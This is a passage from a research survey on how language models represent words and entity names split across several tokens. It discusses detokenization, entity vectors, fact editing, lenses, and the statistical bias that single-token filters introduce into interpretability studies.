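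The first evidence for retrieval comes from the MLP outputs. In the experiment with typos, Kaplan and colleagues applied their lens to each MLP output separately. For 70% of the words, at least one output matched the correct word, usually a few layers before the full vector at that position did. They then artificially split words such as *eating* into *eat* and *ing*, and removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word. These outputs came from only about 5% of layers, but removing them reduced the share of words that the lens could recover from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random outputs made little difference.

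That drop is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers removed the outputs that pointed towards the answer and then measured how well the vector pointed towards it. A second experiment avoids this problem by testing factual recall. Kaplan and colleagues split single-token country names in two and asked for each country's capital. The model answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 95% for unsplit names. Accuracy fell to 74% when they removed random MLP outputs, and to 41% when they removed the outputs that matched the country.

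The model relies on these outputs, but they might help it recall facts about a country it has already recognised rather than rebuild the name. Removing the matching outputs for unsplit country names would help distinguish these possibilities. If accuracy fell as much as it did for split names, the outputs would not be specific to detokenization.

The main evidence for composition is a scaling experiment. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the Layer 1 MLP output by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$ and then declined. They argue that the smooth curve rules out discrete retrieval, which would have produced a threshold or a sudden step.

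This conclusion seems too strong. Scaling the MLP's output changes how much of it the model adds to the residual stream, not how the MLP computed it. Even if the MLP had looked up a stored vector in a single step, adding half of that vector and then all of it could move the result gradually. A more informative experiment would vary the MLP's input, for example by moving in small steps from the attention signal for *po* to the signal for *err*, and check whether the output changes gradually or jumps from one word to another.

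The two positions are also closer than the terms suggest. Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as "soft" and distinguish it from a dictionary in which each key returns one entry. It combines several vectors to form a word, and the same word may be stored in more than one layer. Busigin and Pinter's evidence concerns how the model processes a given input. A network that composes words smoothly can still depend on word-specific knowledge from training.

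Feucht and colleagues point out that nobody could work out the meaning of *patrolling* from *pat* and *rolling*, so it seems the model must have stored something about the combination. But *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in most of the six models it examines, the geometry of composed words resembles that of simple sums of their pieces. The six models fall into three groups with different ways of composing words, so a single account may not fit them all.

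Mehta and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from how models assemble *Lay* on the way to *Layla*. They argue that the internal lexicon contains both whole words and fragments that serve as intermediate steps. Forming *Lay* first fits gradual composition, but a store of common fragments and words could produce the same result.

The dispute matters for the single-token filter because the two accounts differ on rare words. If a model can recognise only words it has stored, many rare words will never get a proper representation, and results for common words won't apply to them. If it mostly composes words from their pieces, it could build a reasonable representation even of a word that rarely appeared in its training data. Existing experiments do not settle which account is closer to the truth.

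### What artificial splits leave out

Busigin and Pinter compare each artificially split word with its single-token original, so their experiments use only single-token words, as the studies described earlier do. Most of these words are common.

Artificial splits are also unusual inputs, because the tokenizer normally turns *advanced* into one token during training and the model rarely sees it as *advance* + *d*. A naturally split word usually appears in the same pieces each time, so the model can learn that combination. Artificial splits could therefore make detokenization look harder than it is. They could also make it look easier, because the model has seen these words so often, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

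Another limitation is that canonicity treats any departure from the single-token vector as a partial failure. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that a model might represent a split word differently and still use it correctly. Canonicity matches behaviour closely but imperfectly. Even the best fifth of splits changed the top prediction 22% of the time.

Independent evidence from a more extreme kind of split supports the general account but has the same restriction. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models test questions split into single characters. They counted a normal token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position in the text. At the best layer, Gemma 2 9B recovered about 96% of tokens, Llama 3.2 3B between 56% and 71%, and Qwen2.5 7B between 51% and 55%.

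In the same study, blocking attention between the characters of the same token in the first five layers lowered recovery. Removing the directions of the recovered tokens from early layers onwards reduced the number of correct answers, while removing them only in later layers had little effect. Both results fit the view that the model rebuilds words early and then relies on them.

Recovery does not explain the differences between models, though. Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost 31 to 36 percentage points of accuracy when it received single characters, while Qwen lost only 2 to 9. Longer tokens were harder to recover, especially for Qwen, which recovered 86% of two-character tokens but 39% of those with five or more characters. The measure looks only for tokens in the vocabulary, so for a word that the tokenizer normally splits, it would count recovery of the usual pieces but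 can't show whether the model has rebuilt the whole word.

There is good evidence that language models put naturally split words back together, but little evidence about how they do it. Kaplan and colleagues measured higher attention between pieces in the first layers, which is consistent with the first stage that Busigin and Pinter describe, but no experiment has traced both stages in words without a single-token form.

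Busigin and Pinter leave open whether their mechanism applies to rare words, technical terms and proper names, where they think detokenization may matter most. Testing this would require a different standard of success, such as whether the model uses the word correctly. A researcher could ask a model to define several hundred technical terms and check whether the early-layer probe predicts which definitions will be wrong.

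## How are entities with long names represented?

Long names pose problems that common words split into several tokens do not. *Beats* and *Music* are ordinary words, but neither suggests a company owned by Apple, so the model must learn what the combination refers to. A rare surname may instead be split into fragments that give almost no clue to the person, as when one tokenizer splits *Mandelbrot* into *Mand*, *el*, *bro* and *t*.

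Neither name has a single-token form to compare with, so researchers can't measure canonicity. They have to use other tests, such as whether the model recalls facts about the entity, whether it can write out the name from one vector, and whether different mentions of the entity get similar vectors. The vector at the last token of a name does well on most of these tests, but it often doesn't encode the full spelling.

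### Where facts about an entity gather

The early evidence comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is *Seattle*. In the first run they recorded all the internal vectors. In the second they added random noise to the embedding of every token in the name, which usually spoiled the answer. In the third they kept the noise but restored one vector from the first run. The effect of that vector is

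$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise, one vector restored}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise}).$$

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about an entity when the model processes the last token of its name.

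They then edited the weights of one such MLP to change individual facts, and the model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems about where the model stores facts, because other researchers later changed facts by editing weights elsewhere, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*.

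Geva and colleagues studied how information moves from the name to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. They stopped the final position from attending to chosen tokens over several consecutive layers. Blocking attention to the whole name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Part of this drop was an artefact, because blocking attention to the first token of a prompt hurts the prediction whatever that token is. When they left the first token unblocked, the drop was at most 40%.

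The next experiment blocked the final position from attending to all but one token of the name. In GPT-2 XL, the prediction usually survived if the remaining token was the last one. If it was the first or the second-to-last, the answer typically lost 50 to 100% of its probability.

They also applied the logit lens to the last token of each name and checked how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. In the upper layers, the share was close to 50%. For *Iron Man*, the list included *Marvel*, *Avenger* and *Stark*. When they averaged the input embeddings of a name's tokens instead, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. Most of these associations are therefore added after the input embeddings, mainly by the early MLPs. Removing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs lowered the share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered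 it by less than 30%.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes accumulation at the last token as the standard account. However, MLPs may not play the same role in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the last token.

### Regenerating a name from one vector

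If the last token of *Eiffel Tower* represents the whole name, the model should be able to write the name from that vector alone. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested this in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. They took the last-token vector $z^\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and fed it to the model in place of an ordinary input embedding. With it they supplied a task vector $\theta_\ell$, which works like an instruction to write the name. They trained one task vector per layer, without changing the model, to maximise

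$$\sum_{\text{names}} \log p\big(\text{name} \mid z^\ell, \theta_\ell\big).$$

In a second version of the test, the model also received the original sentence and could copy the name from it. The names came from CoNLL-2003, a collection of labelled news sentences. About 87% of the names in the test set had at least two tokens, and some had as many as twelve. As a control, Morand and colleagues trained new task vectors to regenerate random sequences of three tokens. The table shows how often Phi-2, one of their best models, produced exactly the right text at its best layer.

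| Text to regenerate | From the vector alone | With the original sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Names | About 65% | 93% |
| Random three-token sequences | 9% | 19% |

The control shows that the last-token vector is not simply a record of the last few tokens. The 19% is surprisingly low, since the model only had to find the right place and copy three tokens. Capital letters help show where names begin, which may bias the comparison in their favor.

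Names that were common in the Pile, a large training dataset, were easier to regenerate than rare ones, and the number of tokens made less difference. A long but common name can therefore be easier to regenerate than a short, rare one, although the single-token filter removes both.

Some of the failures were close. Phi-2 wrote *Yangon* for *Rangoon*, which is the same city, and *John Major* for *Major*, so the exact-match score understates how often the vector identifies the entity. It also wrote *Carlo Mazzone* for *Roberto Mancini*, another name from Italian football, which suggests that some vectors capture only the kind of person.

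Morand and colleagues also conclude that models can represent entities they never saw in training. They base this on the high success rate when the sentence is available, but they give no separate score for names known to be absent from the training data. To copy an unfamiliar name, a model has to find where the name starts and ends, but it doesn't need to know anything about the entity.

A single vector can hold a long name. When the researchers optimised a vector from random noise, they could make the model write almost any name of reasonable length. They suggest that models don't normally store the full name in one vector, since the models can look back at the text.

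### Averages and the Entity Lens

Morand and colleagues also tried averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a name. At the input, this raised the success rate without the sentence from 33% to 51%, although the average loses the order of the tokens, and the model wrote *YALIT* for *ITALY*, for example. Last-token vectors from the middle layers did better, at up to 64%, so they must contain more than a mixture of the input tokens. Averaging also helped in later layers, as did a trained linear layer meant to remove information about the context.

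In another experiment, the researchers trained a linear map on 50 examples to turn a landmark's vector into its country's vector. With unmodified last-token vectors, the map recovered the country's exact name about 74% of the time, and averaging or cleaning the vectors made the results worse. The last token is therefore better for recovering what the model associates with a name, although an average is better for recovering the name itself.

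The Entity Lens applies the same task vectors at any position in a text to show which name the model would write there. In Phi-2, on the text "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it gives *Paris* at *Lights* in layer 26. At *iconic* in layer 32, it gives *Eiffel Tower's iconic*, while the logit lens shows only *E*.

The lens has two weaknesses. It gives one name per vector instead of a ranking, and it produces a name even when there is none to find. For example, it gives *U.S. News & World Report* for the input embedding of *The*.

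The version that also receives the sentence is harder to trust, because the model may just be picking a name from the text. In "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells", this version usually gives *Mandelbrot* at the word *latter*. Morand and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has resolved the reference, but the result is the same for the input embedding of *latter*, which contains no information about the sentence.

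### Telling entities apart

A good representation should also distinguish entities that share a name, such as Georgia the country and Georgia the US state, and be similar across different names for the same entity. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested both properties in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, using about 160,000 sentences that mention 7,877 entities.

They averaged the last-token vectors of each entity's mentions to get a centre, then assigned every mention to the nearest centre. Purity, $P$, is the share of mentions that belong to the most common entity in their group. Inverse purity, $I$, is the share of mentions assigned to the centre of their own entity. The two combine into

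$$F_1 = \frac{2PI}{P+I}.$$

The table shows the area under the curve of $F_1$ against difficulty, where 1 means perfect grouping at every difficulty level. For shared names, difficulty depends on how evenly a name is divided among its possible entities. For varied names, it depends on how much the spellings differ. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, is included as a baseline.

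| Vectors | Shared names | Varied names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, input | 0.381 | 0.290 |
| Llama 2 7B, layer 8 | 0.868 | 0.817 |
| Llama 2 7B, final layer | 0.877 | 0.635 |
| GPT-2, best layer | 0.801 | 0.663 |
| FastText | 0.352 | 0.611 |

Across the five models tested, the best layers scored between 0.80 and 0.89 for shared names and between 0.66 and 0.84 for varied ones. Averaging all of a name's tokens gave nearly the same pattern as using the last token. The main difference was at the input, where averaging did better on varied names, probably because it includes more of the spelling. Once the model has processed a name, the last token seems about as good as the average for identifying the entity.

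These scores probably overstate how well models separate entities in ordinary text. Sakata and colleagues fed in each sentence twice and took the name's vector from the second copy, when the model had already seen the words that follow the name. They also reduced each vector to 20 numbers with a method that uses the entity labels to find the most useful directions. The results therefore show that the vectors contain information that distinguishes entities, but a researcher without labels might not find such clear groups. They left out entities with fewer than five mentions, so the study is less informative about rare names.

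Different names for the same entity can also lead to different answers. The researchers asked Llama 2 7B to complete sentences such as "[name] was founded in" for 20 organisations that each have several similar names and 20 that each have very different ones. On average, 71% of the answers about an organisation matched the most common answer for it in the first group, compared with 39% in the second.

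### Copying by token or by concept

If the last token of a name represents the whole name, other parts of the model should be able to copy the name from there. Feucht, who also led the token erasure study described earlier, looked for attention heads that do this. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these heads from token induction heads, which were already known to copy text one token at a time.

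Their method depends on names with several tokens. Suppose a prompt contains random tokens followed by *waxwing*, which the tokenizer splits into *w*, *ax* and *wing*. The random tokens then appear again, followed by *w*, and the model has to predict *ax*. The researchers took each head's output at the position just before the second *w* and patched it into a prompt that had no earlier *waxwing* to copy. They scored the head by its effect on the second token of the name, $c_2$:

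$$\text{score} = \text{average}\big[P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{unpatched})\big].$$

A head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of *w* at that position, while a head that raises the probability of *ax* one step later may be copying the whole word. The researchers ran this test on 1,024 names in four models. They could not have run it with the single-token filter, because a single-token name has no second token.

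Replacing the names with random sequences reduced the largest effects on the second token by at least two-thirds. The concept heads therefore seem to copy meaningful units, not just any two tokens in a row. They tend to attend to the end of a name, whereas token heads attend to the token they are about to copy.

Disabling the concept heads in Llama 2 7B made it worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. When the token heads were disabled instead, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. It copied English words well in both cases. With 32 token heads disabled, it began to paraphrase sentences that it was supposed to copy exactly. The results for Pythia were less clear.

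The two routes were less separate for single-token words, where token heads may also help with tasks that depend on meaning. A study limited to such words might therefore have missed how different the routes are.

The two routes could also explain why Phi-2 regenerated far more names when the sentence was in its context. The last token may identify the entity while token heads copy the spelling from the earlier positions, but Feucht and colleagues did not test this.

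A long name can also be the answer the model has to produce. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the first token of such an answer takes the most layers to become the top prediction, and later tokens take fewer. This would make sense if the model chooses the entity before it starts writing, but it could also happen because the first token narrows the options, which makes later tokens easier to predict.

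### Does the model recognise the name?

A model may combine the tokens of a name correctly and still have no facts to attach to it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for sparse autoencoder features that distinguish these cases. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature at the last token of the name:

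$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}},$$

where $f$ is the share of names in each group that activate the feature. They found features that respond almost only to known entities, and others that respond almost only to unknown ones. The best ones were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity.

Some examples suggest that the "known" and "unknown" features in Gemma 2 2B respond to the combination of words in a name rather than to its token count, which tends to be higher for rare names. The "known" feature responds to the Beatles song *Yellow Submarine*, while the "unknown" feature responds to the invented *Turquoise Submarine* and to *Wilson Brown*, an invented player whose first name and surname are both common.

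These features also affect behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused to answer almost every question, even about famous people. Strengthening the "known" feature made refusals slightly less common, and the model sometimes invented facts instead. The features also changed how much later attention heads attended to the name when retrieving facts about it. The interventions were large, about twice the usual length of the model's internal vector, but the researchers used random features of the same strength as a control.

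A model may fail to act on this signal. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that the internal activations of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, separated familiar from unfamiliar entities almost perfectly at every model size. Yet only two of the models' 2,520 answers were "I don't know."

Researchers choosing names for a concept set would do better to check whether the model recognises each name than to count its tokens. Combining single-token first names and surnames can still produce people who never appeared in the model's training data.

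### Is the last token enough?

The most direct evidence comes from another experiment by Geva and colleagues. They varied which positions an attention layer could attend to and counted how often its top token at the final position of the prompt was the correct answer.

| Positions available | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The whole name and the final position | 42.1% | 44.4% |
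| The last token of the name and the final position | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| All except the last token of the name | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| All except the name | 30.2% | 27.8% |

When the rest of the prompt was unavailable, GPT-2 XL did as well with the last token of the name as with the whole name, while GPT-J did almost 10 percentage points better with the whole name. Both models also did better with the earlier tokens than with none of the name, so the earlier tokens seem to contain some useful information, especially in GPT-J. Some of the difference could come from the first position in the prompt, which matters whatever token it holds and is often part of the name.

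The drug-name study described earlier also found a substantial effect at the second-to-last token. But information about an entity does not usually spread to the words around its name. In an experiment from *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026), the final position could attend to those words but not to the name. The model generally could not recover the entity unless the words were a description both true of the entity and closely associated with it.

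The choice of layer also matters. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) patched the vector at an entity's position from one prompt into another. This transferred the entity's identity in 90 to 100% of cases in the early and middle layers, but in only 2 to 4% in late layers. By then the information had already reached the prompt's final position, where patching worked 88 to 97% of the time. A late-layer vector at the end of a name may still identify the entity, but changing it will rarely change the answer.

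The last token of an entity's name, in the early to middle layers, is a sensible default for studying how a model recalls facts about that entity. A researcher who needs the exact name, or wants to remove the entity from the model's processing completely, should include the earlier tokens too.

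## Do findings on single-token words hold for multi-token ones?

Only some findings on single-token words hold for multi-token ones. In an early test of factual knowledge, a model did much worse on facts with multi-token answers, and some editing methods that work on single-token targets fail on longer ones. Other results barely change. When a gap does appear, it is harder to explain, because multi-token words are usually rarer and researchers may be measuring them at the wrong position or layer. The gap may therefore have little to do with token count.

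### How large can the bias be?

Suppose a researcher gives every concept a score, such as how often a probe identifies it correctly, and wants the average over some population of concepts. Let $p$ be the share of the population that passes the single-token filter, $m_1$ the average score of the concepts that pass, and $m_0$ the average score of the rest. The true average is $p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$, but the filtered study reports $m_1$. Its error is

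$$m_1 - \big[p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0\big] = (1-p)(m_1 - m_0).$$

As an illustration with invented scores, let $m_1 = 0.90$, $m_0 = 0.60$ and $p = 0.01$, which is close to the share of single-token entries in the multilingual WordNet. The true average is 0.603, so the study overstates it by 0.297. Now weight each word by how often people use it, and suppose that single-token words make up 70% of the weighted total. With the same two averages, the true figure is 0.81 and the error falls to 0.09. (In practice the weighting would change the averages too.)

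Both calculations are legitimate. Weighting by use makes sense for a researcher who wants to know how a probe will perform on an ordinary page of text, but less sense for one who wants to know what share of dictionary concepts a model represents well. A paper that says only that its probe works on "words" does not specify the target population, and in this example that choice changes the error by a factor of more than three.

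When $m_1 = m_0$, the filter doesn't change the average, even if it removes 99% of the concepts. The same algebra applies when comparing two methods, with each average replaced by the difference between the methods' scores. A filtered study can therefore report scores that are far too high and still rank two methods correctly, as long as the better method's advantage is similar in both groups.

The formula says nothing about findings that aren't averages, such as the role of a particular attention head in the GPT-2 name-copying circuit.

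### Recalling facts

The LAMA test included only facts with single-token answers. Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) built a similar test, *X-FACTR*, without that restriction. They drew 1,000 facts for each of 46 relations, favouring common facts, and wrote prompts in 23 languages. More than 75% of the facts in their source database involved multi-token entities.

Jiang and colleagues ran their most detailed comparison on M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT. This model fills gaps in a sentence, so they had to decide how many gaps to leave for the answer. In English, they tried one to five and kept the answer with the highest confidence. They also compared several ways of filling the gaps, four of which appear below with their accuracy in English.

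| How the model fills the gaps | All facts | Single-token answers | Multi-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 13.57% | 22.40% | 5.57% |
| Most confident token first, then revise | 13.72% | 19.44% | 7.48% |
| The same, updating confidence after each change | 12.00% | 12.91% | 10.08% |
| The same, also tracking several candidate answers | 10.84% | 9.29% | 11.06% |

A single-token filter would have raised the reported score from 13.57% to 22.40% with the simplest extraction method, but lowered it from 10.84% to 9.29% with the last one. The model and its training are the same in every row, so the direction of the bias depended on how the researchers extracted the answers.

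The more elaborate methods found more long answers but sometimes chose one when a short answer was right. When asked what language Enrique Iglesias communicated in, the model answered *his own words* instead of *Spanish*. Accuracy rose by about three-quarters on average across languages when Jiang and colleagues supplied the correct number of tokens. Much of the difficulty with multi-token answers therefore came from choosing a length, though facts with long answers may also have been rarer.

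Current models generate text from left to right and can end an answer after any number of tokens. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested 16 of them on three sets of English questions. LAMA's rule would have discarded roughly nine in ten of these questions because their answers were longer than one token. The paper's main results use only the multi-token answers.

Giving each model the first token of the correct answer and letting it continue corrected between 22% and 49% of its errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 percentage points on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer hints combined.

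Models therefore often fail at the start of a multi-token answer but can finish it once they have the right first token. If so, single-token and multi-token recall share their hardest step, and there is some reason to expect findings to carry over. But the first token also reveals part of the answer. Supplying it corrected about two-thirds of errors where that token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and under a third where it had ranked below the top thousand.

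The experiment also shows a risk in first-token scoring, because a correct first token doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Every model still got more than half of its original errors wrong after receiving the correct first token. Even for single-token answers, where the hint was the complete answer, accuracy reached only 86 to 93%, partly because models kept writing and turned *Colorado* into *Colorado River*.

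Answer length may also affect which layers researchers should study. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used the tuned lens to find the layer at which a correct answer first appears. In Pythia 6.9B, this was around layer 15 for single-token answers and layer 25 for the first token of multi-token answers. In Llama 3 8B, the layers were 20 and 25. The paper suggests that the model has to anticipate the rest of a long answer before it can produce the first token.

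Token frequency could also explain some of this difference. The same paper finds that early layers favour very common tokens, so an answer that begins with a common token may appear sooner whatever its length. The comparison includes only facts that the model recalled correctly, so the groups differ in size. For Llama 3 8B, there were 1,868 prompts with single-token answers but only 353 for the first token of three-token answers.

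An effect of answer type can also be mistaken for an effect of token count. *Self-Keyed In-Parameter Memorization for External Memory-Free Dialogue Recall in Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could recall 32 facts from conversations after researchers wrote those facts into the models' weights. The models recalled 81.1% of proper nouns but only 36.9% of descriptive phrases such as *a lighter shade of gray*. Length may not explain this gap, because descriptive phrases also have many acceptable paraphrases, and many proper nouns have several tokens too.

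### Editing facts

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, as in the work by Meng and colleagues described earlier. The standard test for these methods is CounterFact. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that 20,534 of its 20,877 facts (98%) have single-token targets under Llama 3's tokenizer. In KAMEL, a dataset they adapted for comparison, 16% of the 53,287 facts have single-token answers.

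These shares strongly affect what a test can detect. An editing method that succeeded on 95% of single-token targets and failed on every longer one would score 93% on CounterFact but about 15% on a test with KAMEL's mix of lengths.

Park and Jo found a milder version of this problem in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. Edits with single-token targets worked in diffusion models and in ordinary left-to-right models. As targets grew longer, success declined in both, but much more sharply in the diffusion models. A test with only single-token targets would have made the two kinds of model look about equally easy to edit.

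The cause was a detail of the editing method that makes no difference for a single token. To change Lionel Messi's team to *Inter Miami*, the method adjusted the model to predict both tokens from two blanks. But when the model generates an answer, it may fill in one token first and then predict the other from the half-finished answer, which the edit had not covered. Park and Jo added these intermediate stages to the editing procedure and recovered much of the lost performance. The drop therefore came largely from a flaw in the method, and it doesn't show that diffusion models store long answers differently.

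Multi-token edits can also work very well. *KLOD* (2026) proposes an editing method designed to leave other predictions unchanged and tests it on ZsRE, a dataset where 77.1% of targets have several tokens. The success rate stayed above 99.5% even when every token of the target had to be the model's top prediction. The researchers supplied the correct earlier tokens at each step, but if every token ranks first under that condition, a model that always picks its top prediction will also write the whole target without help. The score does not show whether the model then stops, or whether the edit also works for a reworded question.

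*AnyEdit* (2025) reports that two popular model-editing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, perform much worse once the target exceeds 30 tokens. Few names or technical terms are close to that long, so the result applies more to whole passages than to the concepts that a single-token filter removes.

### Reading and steering concepts

There is less evidence on how concept length affects lenses and steering. Gong and colleagues measured how often the J-lens ranks the first token of a hidden intermediate concept in its top ten at one or more of a range of layers. They used 103 prompts with single-token concepts and 2,400 with concepts of two to four tokens. Across five models, the first token remained readable at every concept length.

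This is encouraging, but it shows only that the lens can find the start of a name. The single-token prompts also came from a different collection, and wording strongly affects these rates. When Gong and colleagues reworded 1,518 of the multi-token prompts in three ways, the rate ranged from 42% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3% to 19% for Qwen3 14B. A difference between the two collections could therefore reflect their wording rather than concept length.

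*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* cannot compare interventions by token count, because its token swaps work only on concepts with a single-token name. The researchers suspect that "a portion of the failures" among these swaps occurred because no single token's direction matched the concept. For number words, they also suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the part of its activity that the J-lens captures.

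Another experiment in the same paper gives this suspicion little support. For 90 questions that require an intermediate step, the researchers derived a vector for the intermediate concept from prompts that imply it, and kept only the part that a combination of 25 token directions could express. Swapping this part produced the expected answer in 61% of trials, compared with 60% for swapping two single-token directions. If a poor match with any single token were a common cause of failure, the combination should have done noticeably better. But the concepts tested have single-token names, as *China* does, and the mismatch may be worse for concepts that don't, such as *prompt injection*.

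In a small experiment on Gemma 3 270M, an independent researcher took ten abstract and ten concrete terms and looked for sparse autoencoder features that responded more to one category than the other. The researcher then checked whether the features favored the same category when a word stood alone as when it appeared in a full prompt. Ten of the 20 words had several tokens, and the researcher expected them to give a weaker result, but the correlation was 0.384 for multi-token words and 0.080 for single-token ones.

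Ambiguity is a plausible reason for the difference. The single-token words included *bridge* and *trunk*, which have several meanings, while the multi-token words included *limestone* and *bioethics*, which are more specific. With only ten words in each group, one or two ambiguous words could have caused most of the difference. Still, the result illustrates that $m_1 - m_0$ can be negative, in which case the filter makes a method look worse than it is.

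### Three explanations for a gap

A difference in results between single-token and multi-token words has at least three possible explanations. Token count itself may matter, because the model has to combine several tokens or produce them in the right order. The multi-token words may be rarer, so the model has learned less about them. Or the model may represent both groups equally well, but the researcher reads the representations of multi-token words from the wrong position or layer.

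| Design | What stays the same | What changes | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial splits | The word, its meaning and its frequency | The number of tokens | Whether naturally split words behave the same way |
| Natural words matched on frequency | How often the words occur | The number of tokens | The effects of spelling length, word type and ambiguity, unless these are matched too |
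| Several probe positions and layers | The word and its tokens | Where the researcher reads | Whether any remaining gap comes from rarity or token count |

Artificially splitting a word, such as *table* into *ta* + *ble*, is the cleanest way to test the effect of token count, because the word's frequency stays the same. As described earlier, models usually recover common words from such splits. But token count alone is a crude measure, because where the word is split also matters. Busigin and Pinter compared two ways of splitting *advanced* into two tokens, and these led to very different predictions.

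Rarity is a serious rival explanation because it strongly affects recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, in every language examined, a model was more likely to recall a fact correctly if the fact occurred more often in its training text. In Russian, recall was nearly perfect for facts that occurred more than 1,000 times. Jiang and colleagues favoured common facts when they built their test but did not match single-token and multi-token answers on frequency. The studies of first names described earlier have the same weakness.

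Matching natural words on frequency addresses this problem, but suitable pairs are hard to find with BPE because single-token and multi-token words overlap in frequency mainly near its cut-off. There are more pairs when the tokenizer and the model were trained on different texts, since a word can then be common in one and rare in the other. Even then, most of the matched words will be of middling frequency, so we would learn little about very rare technical terms.

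Another option is to compare two models trained on the same text with different tokenizers, such as those from the SuperBPE experiment described earlier. A phrase such as *by accident* can be one token in one model and two in the other, although its frequency in the text is the same. The comparison isn't perfect, because the tokenizers also split the rest of the text differently.

Researchers can vary the token position they probe to test whether they are looking in the wrong place. Geva and colleagues found that GPT-J had better recall with access to a whole name than with access to its last token alone, so a last-token probe could understate how much the model can recall about long names. The choice of layer can also affect the comparison. If single-token answers typically appear at layer 20 and longer ones at layer 25, a researcher who reads every answer at layer 20 will find a gap that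 shrinks a few layers later.

A study can combine these designs. Suppose a probe scores 0.90 on single-token words and 0.60 on multi-token ones, but the gap falls from 0.30 to 0.12 when the words are equally frequent. Rarity would then probably explain most of the original gap. If reading from a later layer reduced the gap to 0.03, token count could explain little of it.

### Building a fairer concept set

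A fair concept set starts with a population defined before running any tokenizer, such as the 2,000 most common nouns in medical abstracts. The researcher can then take a random sample and check how the tokenizer splits each item in the actual prompts. A researcher who instead starts from the tokenizer's vocabulary and looks for suitable words cannot tell what share of the intended concepts is missing.

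If a filter is unavoidable, the paper should report how many items it removed and what kind they were. The number alone is surprisingly useful. For a score between 0 and 1, the removed items can average anything from 0 to 1, so the true average must lie between

$$p\,m_1 \quad\text{and}\quad p\,m_1 + (1-p).$$

With $m_1 = 0.90$ and $p = 0.7$, this range runs from 0.63 to 0.93. With $p = 0.01$, it runs from 0.009 to 0.999, so the filtered result places almost no limit on the average for the whole population. Any narrower conclusion depends on an assumption about the missing concepts. Readers can better judge that assumption if they know what kinds of concepts are missing, since losing mostly inflected verbs is different from losing every disease name.

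Where the method allows it, researchers should keep the multi-token items and report results separately for one, two, three and more tokens. They should also separate split words from names that contain spaces. Gong and colleagues do this when they describe their prompts: 36.5% of their multi-token concepts are single written words and the rest contain two to four words. Rare token counts may need extra items to give a usable estimate. The researcher can then restore the correct proportions by weighting each group's average $\hat m_k$ by its share $w_k$ of the population:

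$$\hat m = \sum_k w_k\,\hat m_k.$$

Matching on frequency should supplement this estimate, not replace it. The weighted average describes the population as it is, including its many rare multi-token words. The matched comparison helps explain a gap, but it covers only words that have a match, so reporting it alone would replace one kind of selection with another.

Finally, researchers should treat the words they test as a sample. The psychologist Herbert Clark argued in 1973 that many experiments on human language had drawn conclusions about language in general from a handful of words without doing this. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake by placing a few words in many sentences and counting every sentence as an independent observation.

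If a study uses $n$ words in $k$ sentences each, the variance of its average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{word}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{sentence}}^2}{nk},$$

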